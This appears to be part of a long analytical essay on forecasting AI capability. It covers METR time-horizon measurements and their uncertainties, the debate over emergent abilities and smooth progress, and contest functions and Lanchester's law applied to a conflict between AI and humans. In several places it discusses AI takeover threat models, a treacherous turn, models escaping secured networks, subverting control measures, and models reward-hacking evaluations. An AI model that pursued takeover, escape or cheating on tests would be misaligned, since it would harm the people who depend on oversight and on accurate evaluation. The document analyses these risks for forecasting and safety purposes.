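An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or about 65 minutes. This fivefold gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

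That factor can also be read as a delay. If the slope stays the same, new models will complete 320-minute tasks 80% of the time once the 50% horizon has doubled another 2.31 times. That takes about 16 months if the doubling time is 207 days, and about eight months if it is 3.6 months.

The hours in a time horizon are how long a human would take to do the task. People often mistake them for how long an AI can work by itself, but AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may also succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example in its answers to common questions. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person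 between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So we can't tell from the horizon alone whether a model can do a particular dangerous two-hour task, and it might already do that task every time.

A long task, in METR's sense, is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

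### The series since 2019

The table below combines several rounds of measurement. The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues. METR published the values for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, using a revised suite of 228 tasks. The Claude Opus 4.6 value comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figure is the second-hand one from Faisal.

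| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
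| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week | |

The increase in time horizon from GPT-2's two seconds to a 40-hour week is about 16 doublings in seven and a half years. Models improved partly because they got better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16.

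METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The original paper reported 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For 80% horizons it reported 204 days. METR's January 2026 revision shows how much the answer depends on the period and the tasks:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
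|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old values for the three earliest models) |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of tasks changes the slope because it doesn't affect all models equally. On the revised suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Other benchmarks can give different slopes. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models.

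Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from the November update. That is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but longer than METR's January figure of 89 days for models since 2024. The January and November estimates use different task suites, and METR corrected its modelling mistake between them, so the comparison doesn't establish that progress slowed during 2026. It also doesn't support the idea that progress sped up.

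A doubling time of 110 days means a tenfold increase every year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post that appeared after the January revision, had already put recent growth at that rate, up from about threefold annually before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) would take up too much of the spending on computing to keep growing so quickly. If the November figure is right, the slowdown hadn't appeared by the autumn of 2026.

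### Why the newest values are the least certain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If the model completes nearly everything, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long, and small differences on a few hard tasks can change the estimate a great deal. Lee gives this as the reason the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. Anyone estimating in February 2026 when models would reach some dangerous horizon would have had to allow for an error of that size, in addition to any other sources of error.

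The revised suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated within weeks of its release. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives that model's 80% horizon as four hours. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long, which would put it between 16 and 24 hours, at or above the suite's measurement limit.

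Cheating adds to the problem. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, has several people check the suspicious ones, and changes scores where necessary. Near the ceiling, the treatment of these attempts can matter more than the model's honest performance. Suppose a model makes 24 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which 12 succeed honestly, 6 succeed by cheating and 6 fail. For simplicity, estimate the horizon from these attempts alone, with a slope of 0.6 as before:

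| Treatment of the six attempts that cheated | Success rate | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% | 16 hours |
| Leave them out | 67% | 36 hours |
| Count them as successes | 75% | 57 hours |

METR faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its estimate depended on how it scored the cheating. None of the three treatments is plainly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. For someone worried about takeover, skill at evading a test's rules is hardly a reason to rate the model as less dangerous.

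The November update by Kinniment and colleagues raises the ceiling by changing the tasks. According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. The update's full title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and the amount of skilled work needed to time people is one reason to expect this to continue. In the original study, about half of people's attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. If that held for 40-hour tasks, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, getting one successful time for each of 30 tasks would take about 2,400 hours of skilled work, nearly as much as METR collected for the whole original paper.

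The chart also leaves out unreleased models, because METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some public models. So the highest point on the chart shows the best model that METR has measured and published, and a company may already be using a better one internally.

### Disputes over the human times

Everything above depends on the human times, which critics have disputed. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care put into the tasks but rejects the premise that the time an expert needs is a sound measure of a task's difficulty. His example is writing a program that processes payments across time zones and currencies, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Witkin also objects to the people METR timed, whom he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

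On the first point, the data partly support METR. Across its original task suite, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, also finds that human time is a good guide to how hard tasks are for AI overall, although the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. But this may not hold for tasks other than METR's. OpenAI tested models on a set of paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether models succeeded. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a list of limitations on METR's website in January 2026 that he still doesn't know why.

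Witkin is right that the sample is small. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, but 249 were at tasks of 30 seconds or less. For the longer tasks it had 286 successful attempts, or between three and four for each task that anyone was timed on. Most of the people it timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

The effect of any bias on the horizons is harder to determine, because correcting some of the known problems would lower them and correcting others would raise them. The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish the tasks faster than METR's sample, so using their times would shorten the task estimates and lower every model's horizon. METR also ignores failed attempts. Treating a person who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would lengthen the estimates and raise the horizons. Using ordinary averages instead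 of geometric means would also raise them, by about 25%.

Familiarity with a project matters far more than any of these. In a test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly two hours of work for a new freelancer, which someone who knows the project might finish in minutes.

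METR's best answer to Witkin is that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. METR makes this point in the January list, which isn't a reply to him. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also half as long, so the whole line moves down but its slope stays the same. Errors that grow with task length would change the slope, but only slightly, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

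That answer works for the long-run trend and less well for the recent one. Suppose METR has the short tasks right but overestimates the length of tasks of eight hours or more by a factor of two. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to a measured horizon of 16 hours would then appear to be nearly 15 doublings when it was really nearly 14, so the true doubling time would be about 7% longer than the measured one. But the rise from one hour to a measured 16 hours would appear to be four doublings when it was really three, so a measured doubling time of 89 days would really be about 119 days. METR's Tom Cunningham has made this point about the apparent acceleration in 2025. His concern has some basis, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

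Naam offers a different check, based on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' tasks. At 80% success, he puts the AI agents' horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes in Google. His estimates on METR's scale, which he derives from a general index of AI capability, are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He attributes part of the gap to specialists, who may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave the METR-scale estimates three to four times longer. He also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than METR's trend implies.

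OpenAI's figures suggest that this last finding depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16, because the October curve is flatter.

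This rough calculation uses two points for each month and extrapolates the 80% values well beyond their range, and the researchers may have been giving their agents harder work by October. If the pattern is real, though, the steady ratio between 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data doesn't hold for work inside an AI company, where agents are getting much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones.

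Anyone arguing about takeover has to specify which kind of improvement matters. Companies need high reliability before they hand over important work. An AI that would attack at a 20% chance of success, as in the earlier calculation about the treacherous turn, needs much less reliability. METR's method is weakest at very high and very low success rates. Its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the two ends separately, and better results on the hardest tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

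### From long tasks to loss of control

Researchers had thought about the length of tasks well before METR measured it. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra used the term *horizon length* for the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model has made it perform better or worse. Learning to write the next word of a sentence has a short horizon because feedback is immediate, while learning to run a company might have a very long one. In Cotra's account, training for long horizons would take much more compute, so the horizon a task needed strongly affected the report's estimated dates.

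In 2023 Ngo proposed the term *t-AGI* for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts who had a month for each task. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of comparing AI with people in terms of human time.

METR's measure is much less demanding than Ngo's. A one-week AGI has to beat most experts in most fields, whereas a model with a one-week time horizon has to complete half of a set of week-long tasks, mostly in software, to a standard that people in METR's sample could reach. METR's author notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, and he puts the coffee-making horizon of one 2025 model at about two minutes. People alarmed by the chart often treat the two definitions as one. Second Thoughts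 complained in 2025 that people were reading METR's paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the paper said little about AGI and, if anything, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

METR had danger in mind from the start. Its original paper opens with the concern that sufficiently capable AIs could autonomously develop weapons of mass destruction, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. These are long, complex undertakings, so a system that can't complete long tasks probably can't carry them out. A short time horizon is therefore reassuring, and AI companies had already committed to adding safeguards as their models reached particular capabilities. It is a bigger step to conclude that a system is dangerous because it can complete long tasks.

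METR supplied some of the missing reasoning in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), which it submitted to the US government on 15 March, a few days before it published the curve. The submission asked the government to plan around three developments: AI systems were rapidly getting better at long tasks, they were getting better at AI research, and they would plausibly develop unintended goals, conceal them, and resist attempts to remove them. As evidence for the first, METR reported that the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It expected systems to handle month-long tasks within another five years.

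The submission argues that ordinary business decisions could lead from AI systems doing long tasks to humans losing control. Once a system can finish a job with no human involved, organizations have a strong incentive to remove the humans, because they are slower and cost more. People could then lose their part in important decisions even if the AI agents' goals were harmless, and whoever controlled the AI workforce could gain more influence than any existing company or government. If the goals were bad, the systems could do harm much faster than was possible before. This argument requires people to delegate work to AI, but it doesn't require an AI that can outplan humanity. A time horizon is evidence that people could delegate at least some kinds of work. How much they delegate also depends on price, law and trust.

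Extrapolating the trend then added dates to the argument. Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would pass one month of work, which they counted as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They chose a distant milestone partly because large measurement errors would change the projected date relatively little. If every horizon were really a tenth of its measured value, the trend would need another 3.3 doublings, which would delay the date by just under two years at their doubling time. On the reported November figures, the horizon would take about seven months to grow from one work week to four and would reach the milestone around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the original range.

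The same arithmetic limits how much reassurance critics of the chart can offer. If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a constant factor of 33, the date is delayed by about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. A growing gap would delay it further, so Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more than the gap's present size.

By 2026, people well outside AI safety were following the chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors and researchers studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for the highest point on it. Some people used it to make claims that went far beyond software. Marcus quotes a 2025 prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks that take more than an hour. He partly blames METR, because its blog and social media posts left out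 many of the technical paper's qualifications.

METR's author is wary of what people infer from very long time horizons. All the tasks in the suites he describes are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. He asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager over three years, or that it could do the whole job alone. He concludes that the question has no right answer, because none of METR's tasks at the time involved going back and forth with a human. The two readings have very different implications for control, since in the first case a manager is still checking the work.

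The submission to the government also distinguished three capabilities that would amplify the risks from AI, and called for standards for measuring them: working autonomously for a long time, automating AI research, and *control subversion*, which means defeating the measures that keep a system under human control. METR's curve measures only the first, but people who argue from the chart often lose this distinction.

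## Why capability curves look smooth

Extending METR's curve into the future makes sense only if progress is smooth, and people use "smooth" for three different claims. The first is that capability rises at a regular rate *over calendar time*, so next year will have roughly as many doublings as last year. The second is that it rises regularly *with inputs* such as computing power, data and research effort. The third is only that an *average over many tasks* rises regularly, even if performance on individual tasks does not.

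Capability can rise smoothly with inputs such as computing power but unevenly over time. Suppose a model gains 10 points on a test each time its developer uses ten times as much computing power. If each tenfold increase takes two years, the score rises by 10 points every two years. If the next two increases take only six months in total, the score rises by 20 points in that time. The score still forms a straight line when plotted against computing power on a logarithmic scale, but it rises much more steeply over those six months when plotted against the date. METR plots time horizons against release dates, so evidence that capability follows computing power doesn't show that METR's trend will continue at the same pace.

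Smooth progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

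### How averaging smooths a curve

Imagine a test that covers 1,000 abilities. AI either has an ability or lacks it, and each one arrives on a single day. The arrival dates follow a bell curve centred on month 60, with a standard deviation of 20 months. The score is the percentage of abilities that have arrived:

| Month | Score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

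AI learns each of the thousand abilities overnight, but each adds only a tenth of a point to the score, which rises by only about two points in a typical month even where the curve is steepest. If one of the abilities is breaking out of a secured network, learning it might lift the score from 61.3% to 61.4%. The curve would be exactly the same if the dates on which AI learned to break out and to write sonnets were swapped.

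Researchers often measured language models by *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and perplexity fell smoothly as models grew. In a 2021 comment thread, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, the writer Gwern attributed the smooth line to hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus that averaged out. One therefore couldn't tell from the line, for example, how low perplexity had to fall before a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. He wrote that a model that needed 0.80 bits per character on one standard text was useful and one that needed 0.90 was largely useless, a difference that wasn't obvious from the numbers.

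Averaging has this effect only if the abilities arrive more or less independently. If 300 of the 1,000 depended on one missing skill, the score would jump by 30 points when that skill arrived. So a broad score that has risen smoothly for years is evidence that abilities haven't been arriving in large blocks, though any single ability could still have arrived suddenly. The same goes for METR's time horizon, which summarizes a model's results on more than 200 tasks.

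### A chain of 32 steps

When a task needs many steps in a row, a gradual improvement can look abrupt. Suppose a task has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ completes the whole task with probability $p^{32}$:

| Success at each step | Average number of steps completed | Success at the whole task | Length of task completed half the time |
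|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | 69 steps |

Someone who tested only single steps might see a rise in success from 90% to 99% as a minor improvement, even though it took the whole task from nearly impossible to usually done.

The length in the last column roughly doubles whenever the failure rate halves, so steadily reducing errors is enough to produce exponential growth like that in METR's chart. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, success at the 32-step task would climb from 3% to 72% in about a year. With a slope typical of METR's fitted curves, the same climb would take about two years. One likely reason for the slower climb is that METR pools many different tasks, which spreads the rise out.

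In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave models a simulated network exercise with 32 steps. One model completed 16 steps on average, and a later one finished the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. These figures measure different things, but they can be compared by assuming that all the steps were equally hard. A model that averaged 16 steps would then succeed at each step about 95.3% of the time and finish the exercise about 22% of the time. A model that finished 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. An increase of one percentage point in the success rate per step could therefore account for the difference between the two results.

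In a real network, though, some steps are much harder than others. If the first model got through 16 easy steps every time and then reached one it couldn't do, it would have the same average but no chance of finishing. The average number of steps is useful as an early sign, but it doesn't indicate whether the remaining steps are like the earlier ones. Also, with only ten attempts, the later model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

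An improvement in one general skill can move a model down the table quickly. Suppose a model that succeeds at 90% of steps learns to notice each failure and gets one more independent try. It now fails at a step only if both tries fail, so its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that someone who spends 20 years building a company has many smaller skills, such as programming and hiring, and some *meta-skills*, such as learning new skills and working out which one to use, rather than a single 20-year skill. A better meta-skill helps with many tasks at once, so the improvement will still show up in an average over those tasks.

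### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. They called such an ability *emergent*, since nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Typically, accuracy stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks among the examples.

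Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the choice of metric. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their evidence that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, involved multiple-choice accuracy or exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. As in the chain above, a model that gets each character of a 32-character answer right 90% of the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time, while 99% per character raises that to 72%. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to metrics that give partial credit, such as the number of characters that need correcting, most of the jumps turned into smoother curves.

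Later work partly supports them. Shah and colleagues report that another team revisited the cases in Wei's paper and found that it could predict them accurately. Part of the problem was that too few models had been tested, and five data points spread over a huge range of sizes can make a gentle curve look like a step. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that better metrics remove only some of the jumps. One remaining kind appears when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, and the runs split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it. The average over all the runs can still rise gradually with size, as more of them gain the ability.

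Averaging can even create a jump. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) divides test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse and then better, while results on easy questions got better, then worse, then steadily better. For a time these changes cancelled out, as when accuracy on easy questions rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on an equal number of hard ones falls from 30% to 20%, leaving the average at 35%. The average rose sharply once the easy questions began their steady improvement. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where that rise would begin, which they couldn't have done from the flat average.

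Many of the famous jumps were therefore partly artefacts of the metric, but giving partial credit doesn't remove the jump in usefulness. A program that is 97% correct may not run. Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, that some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no straightforward partial-credit version, and that researchers may find the smooth metric only in hindsight.

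### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues base their safety plan for Google DeepMind on an assumption they call *approximate continuity*. They expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI starts to automate AI research, they think capabilities could well jump by a large amount in a short time. The assumption would still hold, because research effort is one of the inputs and would jump too.

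The assumption of smooth progress matters because it lets engineers test safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems. This approach can tolerate some surprises, but a sudden improvement mustn't take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, because the dangers of greatest concern involve complex plans that need reliable execution. Sudden improvements also have to be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses still limit it.

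Their first argument is that a single breakthrough has limited effect on any technology that thousands of people are trying to improve, because the work splits into many subproblems. If the solutions add together, one breakthrough makes little difference to the total, and if every subproblem must be solved, the others remain bottlenecks. They also cite a search through the history of technology, which found that jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure have happened several times but are uncommon.

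The evidence from AI itself is good for averages but weaker for single tasks. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Another study extrapolated broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points. Near the middle of the 1,000-ability curve above, a 20-point error would shift a predicted date by about ten months.

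Shah and colleagues found only a few single tasks on which a model went from guessing to above 90% in one step. In one case, GPT-3 learned to solve a set of mathematical word problems. In another, GPT-4 mastered a task that researchers had picked because language models struggled with it. Both jumps followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, and few new models bring an increase that large. This supports the claim that big jumps are rare when successive models are close in computing power. It is less reassuring if a developer skips several sizes at once, or if users find a new technique that makes models already on sale much more capable, a possibility Shah and colleagues also raise.

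Shah and colleagues regard *threshold effects* as the best argument against expecting smooth progress. Reasoning may have to reach a certain level of coherence before many new capabilities appear "all at once". Something similar happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the method helps only models above a certain size. Shah and colleagues reply that this size is just the point where the method starts to outperform ordinary answering. Average results with the method improve smoothly as models grow. They add that other technologies also have thresholds but rarely improve in sudden jumps, so they expect crossing a threshold to have little effect.

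The reply about chain-of-thought is correct, but it helps only people who were tracking the method before it was worth using. Also, "little effect" here means little effect on general capability, and even a small gain in that could decide a contest between closely matched opponents.

The argument about bottlenecks also offers limited reassurance, because removing the last bottleneck can have a sudden effect. If a project needs ten abilities and a model has nine, the missing one holds the model back, but gaining it makes the whole project possible at once. This can happen even when general capability improves smoothly.

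### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky made a similar objection in the 2021 thread, where he took up Gwern's questions. He asked what it could mean to expect gradual change in the things that matter when nobody knows how they relate to the smooth lines. He compared the usual argument to a shell game in which visible abilities arrive in jumps, somebody points to an underlying line that stayed smooth, and people then conclude that future AI's visible abilities will arrive gradually. He thought there might be plenty of smooth lines even as the world ended. Someone who had watched the same thing happen on a few other planets could use those lines to predict every jump, but nobody has that experience.

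Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. People have to find the right quantity to plot before they can see that the growth rate was constant.

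Christiano answered that he was happy to predict the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, and its results on existing benchmarks. If Yudkowsky thought those were the wrong measures of impact, he could propose others, but Christiano was sceptical if he couldn't. Yudkowsky replied that the important events are milestones, which are often hard to define even afterwards and so hard to bet on. Another participant then challenged Yudkowsky to name and bet on a jump that would come well before the end of the world.

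One participant in the thread also objected that it seems suspicious if the continuous things are always easy to measure and the discontinuous ones always hard. He pointed to a Google paper on chatbots, which found that perplexity had a close linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were. He admitted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, might behave differently.

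Christiano is right that the objection is weak until somebody names an ability. Researchers can then test for that ability directly and give partial credit, as the 32-step exercise does, and they may well anticipate it. His reply is less useful for abilities that nobody has thought to test, or that matter only against a real opponent. Gwern pointed out that chess players earn Elo ratings by playing each other, but there is no Elo rating for taking over the world. He wrote that he would accept such a rating as the baseline for forecasts if it existed and had risen smoothly.

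The two also disagreed about evolution. Yudkowsky cited the step from chimpanzees to humans, which brought far more power than earlier increases in brain size had. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting for science or technology. In his view, progress is smooth in whatever is being optimized, while a technology's other features often change rapidly. Developers will optimize AI for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

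That answers the example, but it also limits his argument to abilities that companies work hard to improve, such as coding and planning. Companies don't try to make models better at escaping human control, so his argument gives no reason to expect that ability to improve smoothly, except where it depends on skills companies do want.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) attributes a similar conclusion to Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that language models are highly predictable in general but highly unpredictable in which abilities appear and when. In the test with 1,000 abilities, for example, someone who knew the bell curve exactly could forecast the score in month 60 to within about three points, nine times out of ten. The same person would need a range from month 27 to month 93 to predict with equal confidence when one particular ability would arrive, with no other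 information about that ability.

For a project that needs ten of the abilities, the range would run from month 73 to month 111. The overall score could be as low as 74% or above 99% on the day the project became possible. To narrow that range, the forecaster would have to find out which ten abilities the project needs and test for each, since a better fit to the curve wouldn't help.

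## How steady gains can suddenly change who prevails

Even if every ability of an AI system improved smoothly, control could still change hands abruptly. The outcome of a conflict depends on the two sides' relative strength, and in some conflicts a small advantage is enough to win. This is the best reason to expect a threshold even if no single ability jumps.

### From relative strength to the chance of winning

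Economists describe this with a *contest function*, a formula that turns the relative strength of two sides into each side's chance of prevailing. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study people who spend money competing for a prize such as a government favour. If $A$ is the AI side's strength and $H$ is the human side's, the AI side wins with probability

$$P = \frac{A^m}{A^m + H^m}$$

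The exponent $m$ sets how steeply the chance rises as the AI side gets relatively stronger. As Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out, the same reasoning applies to wars, elections, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. The table shows how much depends on $m$:

| AI side's strength divided by human side's | AI side's chance, $m$ = 1 | $m$ = 3 | $m$ = 10 |
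|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 56% | 66% | 90% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

The AI side's chance of prevailing changes smoothly in every column. But if the ratio of strengths doubles every year, that chance takes about 13 years to climb from 1% to 99% when $m$ is 1, and only about 16 months when $m$ is 10.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, interpret $m$ as a measure of how little luck matters. In this interpretation, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factor varies a lot, $m$ is low and the weaker side often wins. As $m$ approaches zero, the outcome approaches pure chance, and as $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win.

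A contest also becomes steeper if it has many rounds, because luck averages out. A side with an independent two-in-three chance of winning each round wins a 51-round match about 99% of the time. If each round has an $m$ of 1, the match behaves like a single contest with an $m$ of about 7. A takeover attempt that depended on one gamble would resemble a single round, while a long struggle over thousands of separate computer networks might resemble the match. If one surprise could affect every network at once, the rounds would no longer be independent, and luck would matter more.

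Hirshleifer compared Tullock's formula with another, in which the chance depends on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A-H)}}$$

He thought the ratio formula suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information, and the difference formula suited conflicts where the losers have refuges, information is poor and the winners get tired. Under the difference formula, a side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning the prize, or gets some share of it.

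The choice of formula matters when both sides are growing. Suppose the AI side has a strength of 120, the human side has 100, and both then double. The ratio is still 1.2, so Tullock's formula gives the same chance as before. The difference has gone from 20 to 40, so with $k$ at 0.04 the other formula raises the AI side's chance from 69% to 83%. If humans start behind and match AI's percentage growth, their chance of prevailing therefore falls under the second formula, even though it stays the same under Tullock's. Jia and colleagues note that the two formulas are equivalent once strength is put on a logarithmic scale, so the disagreement is about which scale is right, and nobody knows the answer for AI.

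### Lanchester's square law

The steepest well-known example comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published equations for attrition in battle in 1916. He assumed that every surviving unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -q_H H, \qquad \frac{dH}{dt} = -q_A A$$

Here $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of units on each side, and $q_A$ and $q_H$ are their quality, measured as the number of enemy units each unit destroys per unit of time. It follows that $q_A A^2 - q_H H^2$ stays constant throughout the fight, which is the *square law*. If 1,000 units fight 900 equally good ones to the end, the larger side starts with an 11% lead, destroys the smaller side completely, and has $\sqrt{1000^2 - 900^2}$ units left, or about 436. Even 1,000 against 990 leaves the larger side with about 141. Because the larger side is certain to win, Hirshleifer treats this as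 the limiting case of Tullock's formula in which $m$ is infinite.

Numbers count for more than quality in these equations. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, explains that an extra unit both destroys enemies and dilutes the enemy's fire, while better weapons only destroy enemies. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as good to be evenly matched. This could favour AI, since software is easy to copy, but a copy counts as a unit only if it has something to fight with, such as a drone or access to a network.

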